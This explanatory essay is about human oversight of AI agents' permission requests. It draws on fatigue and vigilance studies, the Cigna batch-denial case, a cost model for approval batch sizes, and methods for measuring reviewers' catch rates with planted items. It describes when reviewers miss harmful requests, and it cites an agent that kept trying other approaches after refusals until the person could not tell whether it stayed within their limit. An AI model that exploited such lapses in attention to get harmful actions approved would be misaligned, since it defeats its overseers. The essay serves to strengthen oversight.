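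Pupils' test scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day (95% interval 0.7% to 1.0%). A break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by 1.7% of a standard deviation (interval 1.2% to 2.2%), enough to offset about two hours of decline. These effects are precisely estimated but very small. A randomly chosen child who had just had a break would outscore one who had not about 50.5% of the time. The effect was larger among weaker pupils. For comparison, the drop in marks from the beginning to the end of a grader's queue was more than ten times as large as the gain from a break.

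School breaks combine rest with food, fresh air and play. A test also differs from a queue of approvals in that nearly every question needs its own answer, so a child can't finish it by pressing the same button 60 times.

Laboratory work on vigilance is closer to the supervisor's task and has found bigger benefits. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely. In Ariga and Lleras's *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011), participants watched for unusually short lines for 40 minutes. Detection fell over time in most groups, but not among people who twice switched briefly to a memory task. The researchers concluded that attention fades when people pursue one goal for too long and that a short change of goal can renew it, so people might not need to rest at all.

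In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted people partway through a vigilance task and gave some a complete rest and others a different task. Those who rested did best afterwards, which fits the theory that watching drains a limited capacity. The two results conflict on whether checking email between two batches of requests would help a supervisor as much as a walk.

Both also used signals that disappear, whereas a permission prompt stays. The evidence is weaker for professionals who set their own pace. Scottish helpline nurses referred fewer callers after a break, but Swedish nurses in a similar job showed no clear change.

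A pause might also weaken the influence of the previous decision. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Gold and Hester (2008) in which people who predicted coin flips showed less of the gambler's fallacy after the coin had "rested". Asylum judges leaned away from their last decision about half as strongly when they had made it the day before as when they had made it the same day, although this difference could be due to chance.

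Rest is unlikely to improve a reviewer's judgment if tiredness wasn't the problem. The students who grew used to app warnings had a night's rest between sessions, but they rejected fewer risky apps as the weeks went on. A reviewer who has learned to approve prompts without reading them will probably keep doing so after a break.

### One click for fifty decisions

Every design so far requires a decision on each item, but a button that approves or rejects a whole batch can remove those decisions, as a case from American health insurance shows.

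In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna denied certain claims. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PXDX, which compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company accepts it. According to former employees, the system sent claims that did not match to company doctors for denial, and the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

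Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," which is 0.2 seconds per claim. Another doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

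Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, which the system can approve automatically if the claim has the right diagnosis code. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details. It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays and do not deny anyone care. The Hospitalist reported that two people insured by Cigna later sued over the system in federal court in California.

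The main claims come from company documents and from former employees, most of them anonymous. This evidence doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, contested the refusal of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. An independent doctor found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. But he was unusually persistent. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that the decisions were good.

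If the former employees are right, the doctors rejected claims without careful review because the system did not call for it, not because of decision fatigue. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, even at the start of a queue. Alan Muney, a former executive who helped design the system, said that making doctors review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more of them.

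Someone at Cigna did make a real decision when the company put a procedure on the list. Before adding a test for nerve damage, the company estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. An "approve all" button for an agent's requests can work the same way. If 40 requests all ask to read files in one folder, the supervisor can sensibly decide about the folder once. But she has then approved a rule, and she will miss any harmful request that fits it. If a batch of 60 requests mixes test runs, package installations and one deletion of remote branches, there is no rule to approve, but the log will still show a person's name beside each request.

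## How many requests should an AI agent put in one batch?

No published experiment seems to have compared how well people judge approval requests in batches of different sizes, so any recommended size has to come from a model. The simple model below suggests about ten for ordinary requests and one or two for requests that could do serious damage. Both numbers depend on assumptions that nobody has checked, but the model shows which facts about reviewers matter most.

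### Three costs

A larger batch interrupts the reviewer less often. It also keeps requests waiting longer, and if she becomes less careful along the way, it lets more harm through. The three costs add up to

cost per request = s/n + w(n − 1)/(2λ) + pL(1 − H(n))

where n is the number of requests in the batch. One interruption costs s, which the n requests share. Requests arrive at a rate of λ per hour, so the first waits (n − 1)/λ hours for the batch to fill and the last doesn't wait at all. The average wait is half of that, and w is the cost of keeping one request waiting for an hour. In the last term, p is the chance that a request is harmful, L is the loss if it passes, and H(n) is the average catch rate over the batch. The formula leaves out wrong refusals and the time spent reading, on the assumption that neither depends on the size of the batch.

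Suppose that an interruption wastes 5 minutes of work, an hour's wait wastes 1 minute, ten requests arrive per hour, and pL is 10 minutes. This pL could mean that one request in 60 does damage that takes ten hours to repair, or that one in 1,000 does damage that takes about a month of work to repair.

The model uses the catch rates that Anthropic reported for its paid testers, which were 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the rate falls in a straight line from the 1st request to the 51st, it drops by 0.24 percentage points per request. The average over a batch of n requests falls half as fast, so H(n) = 0.17 − 0.0012(n − 1) for batches of up to 51. The model also assumes that the reviewer's catch rate returns to 17% after the gap between batches.

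With these numbers, the cost per request in minutes is 5/n + 0.062(n − 1) + 8.3.

| Batch size | Interruption | Waiting | Missed harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 8.30 | 13.30 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.05 | 8.31 | 10.86 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 8.35 | 9.55 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 8.40 | 9.35 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 8.53 | 9.73 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 2.45 | 8.89 | 11.44 |

The best size is about 9. In general, it is

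best n = √( s ÷ (w/(2λ) + pLd/2) )

where d is the drop in the catch rate from one request to the next, here 0.0024. If the catch rate didn't fall at all, the best size would be 10, so the decline changes the answer by a single request.

The exact batch size hardly matters, since any size from 6 to 14 adds at most seven seconds per request compared with the best one. The best size grows with the square root of the time lost to each interruption, so that time would have to quadruple for the best size to double. The work lost while waiting for approval matters more because it can vary so much. One minute lost per hour of waiting is a reasonable estimate for an agent that gets on with other tasks. If the agent stops until it has an answer, it may lose the full hour, and the best size is then 1.

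### A low start costs more than a decline

The next table shows what happens when the stakes change. All losses are per request.

| pL | Best batch size | Loss from starting at only 17% | Extra loss from the decline, best size | Extra loss from the decline, batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 50 seconds | under 1 second | 4 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 9 | 8.3 minutes | 6 seconds | 35 seconds |
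| 100 minutes | 5 | 83 minutes | 29 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 minutes | 2 | 14 hours | 72 seconds | 59 minutes |

Higher stakes call for smaller batches, because a small fall in the catch rate then does more harm than an extra interruption. But at every level of stakes, most of the loss comes from the low starting catch rate, which isn't in the formula for the best batch size. Even in a batch of 50, the decline in the catch rate causes only a fourteenth as much loss as the low start.

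At the highest stakes, cutting the batch from 50 to 2 saves about 58 minutes per request, out of a total of nearly 15 hours. Raising the starting catch rate from 17% to 45% would save almost five hours. (No sensible team would rely on a 17% reviewer when a single request carries an expected loss of 14 hours. It would take the dangerous permission away from the agent.)

Clearer requests are one way to raise the whole curve. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, clearer requests raised the catch rate from 45.0% to 75.8%, but each decision took about 17 seconds longer and people refused more of the harmless requests. If pL is 10 minutes, the extra catches are worth about 3 minutes per request, which justifies the extra reading and refusals unless a wrong refusal loses more than about 48 minutes. Half of the requests in that experiment were malicious, so the gain in a real queue is probably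 smaller, but it would have to be far smaller to be worth less than a change in batch size.

Long batches harm a good reviewer's decisions more than a weaker reviewer's. If a reviewer's catch rate starts at 80% and falls to 60% by the 51st request, the decline over a batch of 50 adds about half as many misses as she would have made at her starting rate. The best batch size barely changes (8 instead of 9 when pL is 10 minutes), but keeping to it matters more for a team with careful reviewers.

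### Does a gap between batches reset the reviewer?

The case for small batches at high stakes depends on each new batch starting at 17% again. If the catch rate depends only on how many requests the reviewer has answered that day, she misses the same number however the software groups them. The best batch size is then 10 at every level of risk, because batch size affects only interruptions and waiting.

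Anthropic counted the prompts in a session but did not test whether a break restored the catch rate. Rest restores detection in some vigilance experiments, but people recover more slowly from habituation to warnings. In the eye-tracking study by Vance and colleagues, they recovered only about halfway overnight.

A partial reset would make small batches more attractive than they are in the model, because they give the reviewer more chances to recover. If each gap restored half of what the reviewer had lost, the best size would be 8 when pL is 10 minutes and 1 when it is 1,000 minutes. This assumes that every gap restores the same share. But at ten requests an hour, a batch of 9 arrives every 54 minutes and a batch of 2 every 12 minutes, and the shorter gap may restore much less.

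The straight line is also a guess. It is drawn through only two points, which are uncertain because they come from different testers. Responses to warnings weaken most in the first few repetitions, so the catch rate may drop quickly and then level off. If half of the decline happens by about the fifth request, the best batch sizes are 7 and 1 instead of 9 and 2.

Anthropic's testers answered prompts one at a time in the middle of a coding task, so their catch rates may not apply to someone who sits down to review a batch.

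### Models of tired and hurried reviewers

Engineers have worked on similar problems for people who monitor cameras or supervise drones. Their models are more elaborate than the one above, but most also rely on assumptions about how people behave.

*Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) models an operator whose accuracy depends on how long she spends on each item, not on how tired she is. Her chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve, f, which stays low until a critical time and then climbs steeply. If she has N identical items and a total time T, her best policy is to split the time equally among m items and drop any others, choosing m to maximise m × f(T/m).

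Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 60 requests, and she catches 5% of harmful requests after one minute of reading, 50% after two and 95% after three. If she gives each request one minute, she catches 5%. By the formula, she should instead read 23 of them for 2.6 minutes each. She then catches about 86% of the harmful ones among those 23, or a third of all the harmful requests in the queue. If the software holds the other 37 instead of letting them through, they can't do damage while they wait.

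Srivastava and colleagues find that when every waiting item loses value with time, the operator should hurry at the start of a fixed queue and slow down towards the end. A minute spent on the first of 60 items delays all 60, and the number delayed falls to one by the last item. A sensible reviewer under this pressure would therefore catch more late in the queue than early, whereas the usual worry is that reviewers catch less as the queue goes on.

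Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, model the operator's state of mind as a level that rises while she works and falls while she rests. She works fastest at a middle level, between boredom and overload. Careful review takes longer than normal review and, in their numerical example, raises the level almost twice as fast. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy for an operator above the middle level changes at fixed queue lengths. She should review carefully when few items are waiting, switch to normal review when there are more, rest when there are more still, and skip items when the queue is very long.

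In this model, overload makes people slower but no less accurate, and the paper contains no data from real operators. It does suggest that a reviewer who sees 60 requests waiting may have good reasons to read each one less carefully. Gupta and Srivastava advise designers to control how fast tasks arrive, so that skipping a task is never the best choice. For an agent, this could mean starting no new risky work once a certain number of requests are pending.

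Other models set the pace by how busy the operator has been. In *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), software suggests a rest whenever the operator's utilisation, the share of time she spends working, passes a threshold. The rest lasts τ × ln(u/u₀), where u is her current utilisation, u₀ is the best level and τ sets how quickly utilisation falls while she rests. At 90% utilisation, with a best level of 60%, she would rest for about 0.4τ. The paper treats fatigue as something that builds up over hours. If that is right, fatigue can't explain much of a decline over 60 ten-second requests, which take only ten minutes in total.

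An operator may also ignore requests when she gets too many. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) models someone who manages several drones while software asks her to help track a moving target. Each request adds to her workload and makes her more likely to ignore a request, so the software has to balance the improvement in tracking from asking now against the greater chance that she ignores later requests.

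Two papers from 2026 apply the same idea to AI. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system to decide whether an image classifier or a person should handle each case. In a test with 200 images per session, the simulated people started at 70% to 90% accuracy, improved over the first 5 to 20 images, and then declined towards 40% to 50%. The classifier was right 65% of the time, so it made sense to use people while they were fresh and rely on the classifier later. The trained system did better than methods that ignore fatigue, and sharing the work did better than leaving it all to the people or the classifier.

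This shows that the method works if people tire in that way. Zhang and colleagues took the general shape of the curve from psychology but did not test any people. They also assume that people recover overnight but hardly at all within a session, and in that case splitting a queue into batches does not improve the catch rate.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* applies a simpler curve to agents. The study uses 125 actions, such as installing a package or deploying software, which its author labelled as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A language model scores the risk of each action, and every action above a threshold goes to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity. After that, each further review lowers its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

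| Reviews before reliability falls | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring every action is worse than referring some, because harmless actions use up the reviewer's capacity before she reaches the dangerous ones. The paper states that this result follows from its assumed fatigue curve. The best shares to refer also don't carry over to ordinary work. The author labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or forbidden, so it isn't surprising that the best policy refers about two thirds of all actions. In a queue with one harmful request in 60, the best share could be far lower.

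Anthropic's much gentler decline can produce the same effect. In a queue of 51, the reviewer has a 17% chance of catching the first request if it is harmful. Asking about that request pushes the 50 later ones back by one place, which lowers the chance of catching each harmful one by 0.24 percentage points, or 12 points in total across the 50. Asking lowers the expected number of catches if the first request is less than about 70% as likely to be harmful as the average later one. A test run or a read of a project file is probably far below that threshold.

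### Choices for a real queue

The table lists what a team could do and whether anyone has tested it with approval requests.

| Choice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Let routine requests through without asking | Automatic checks catch many dangerous commands, but one small experiment found no gain in reviewers' care | Partly tested |
| Show what an action would do and why | Higher catch rate in a small experiment | Tested |
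| Put consequential requests first, or ask about them alone | Code reviewers found more bugs in the first file than in the last | Inferred |
| Cap a batch at about ten | The model above | Inferred |
| Divide the queue between reviewers | Arithmetic from Anthropic's decline | Inferred |

The case for filtering is the strongest. If software removes 40 harmless requests from a queue of 60, the reviewer has 40 fewer decisions to make, and the average catch rate on Anthropic's line rises from about 10% to 15%. The share of harmful requests also rises from one in 60 to one in 20, which may make the reviewer more alert. But when Yan removed 8 of 18 prompts, participants did not become visibly more careful. A filter can also let harmful requests through.

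According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approval if its automatic filter blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person then reviews work that has already looked suspicious, so harmful requests are probably more common than usual.

The remaining requests could be much clearer. Wang and colleagues found that most production systems show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow "this action". Previews of changes give more information, but the products that have them mostly use them for file edits. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. That would also help a reviewer see which requests deserve her time. The model doesn't account for people who give up, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes from users' reports that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

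Putting consequential requests first has little downside. On Anthropic's line, a reviewer would have about a 17% chance of catching the branch deletion at the front of the queue, compared with 6% at place 47. If people need a warm-up, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the best place would be a few requests in. The software must also be able to recognise consequential requests. If the dangerous ones always come first, the reviewer may learn to skip the rest, including any harmful request that the software ranked too low.

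Based on the model, the most serious requests should probably be kept out of large batches. A team could have its agent send requests involving production databases or remote deletions one at a time, as soon as they come up, and group ordinary requests into batches of about ten.

A cap on batch size should not separate requests that belong together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on why human oversight of agents wears down, proposes that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once. This is safe only if the agent works on a copy or can undo its changes. For deletions, payments and messages, the reviewer has to see the batch before anything runs.

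After one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the limit they had tried to set. When a reviewer refuses one request in a batch, software could hold the others that serve the same purpose and ask the reviewer whether the refusal covers them.

If two reviewers split a queue of 51 in half, the average catch rate on Anthropic's line rises from 11% to 14%, for the same total reading time. If both review every request and either can refuse it, they catch about 21% but take twice as long. The 21% assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is optimistic when both see the same uninformative command. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that someone who doesn't benefit from the approval review consequential actions. A developer waiting for the result has more reason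 to approve a request carelessly than a coworker does, but the coworker knows less about the task.

### Measuring a team's own curve

Anthropic's numbers may be a poor guide for a team that maintains its own production systems. The team can measure its own catch rate by planting test items in its approval queue, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

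A high approval rate in the logs doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is accepting requests reflexively, because a careful reviewer also approves most requests when nearly all of them are harmless. This limits how well approval logs can support a test proposed in a draft standard for banks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard, which describes what a bank's agents may do and who controls them. Under the draft, a bank's claim about how much autonomy an agent has fails if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance.

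The items should resemble requests that have gone wrong before, such as one to delete more branches than the user intended. They should also be clearly wrong to anyone who understands them, because a disputed item measures caution more than attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Each bad item needs a harmless counterpart, such as a request to delete a branch the team has already merged, so that the team can measure false alarms and calculate d′.

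Software then inserts each item at a random place in the queue. The real requests can stay in a sensible order, because randomizing the items' places is enough to ensure that a difference between early and late catch rates can't come from the items' content. Adding items is safer than Anthropic's method of changing the text of a real prompt, in which a reviewer who approves the fake command also approves a real one she hasn't seen.

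The number of items depends on the size of the fall that the team wants to detect. To compare the first half of the queue with the second half, it needs about

items in each half = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates in the two halves. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For a fall from 60% to 45%, the answer is 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 items in each half and 340 in total. If ten reviewers each work through one queue a day with one planted item in it, that takes about seven weeks.

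A decline like the one in Anthropic's study would take longer to detect. If the rate falls linearly from 17% to 5%, it averages about 14% in the first half and 8% in the second, so the formula gives about 430 items per half. Planting items only near the beginning and end would increase the difference, but reviewers might notice. The formula also assumes the answers are independent. Ten people who each answer 34 items provide less information than 340 people who answer one each, so the analysis should compare each reviewer's early answers with their own late ones.

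The same method can test the reset. The team would randomly vary batch sizes and the gaps between batches, then check whether reviewers catch more problems at the start of a new batch than at the end of the last one. If they don't, small batches will not help.

Planting bad requests to test reviewers somewhat raises the catch rate being measured, because people are better at spotting things they see more often. If a queue of 60 has about one bad request, planting another roughly doubles the share of bad requests. A team may keep the higher catch rate if it continues planting them and tells reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

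Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted item could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer's attention has slipped. A reviewer who consistently catches 60% of bad requests will still miss two in a row 16% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who know that misses count against them may start looking for signs that an item was planted. Their catch rate would then rise even if they missed as many real harmful requests as before.
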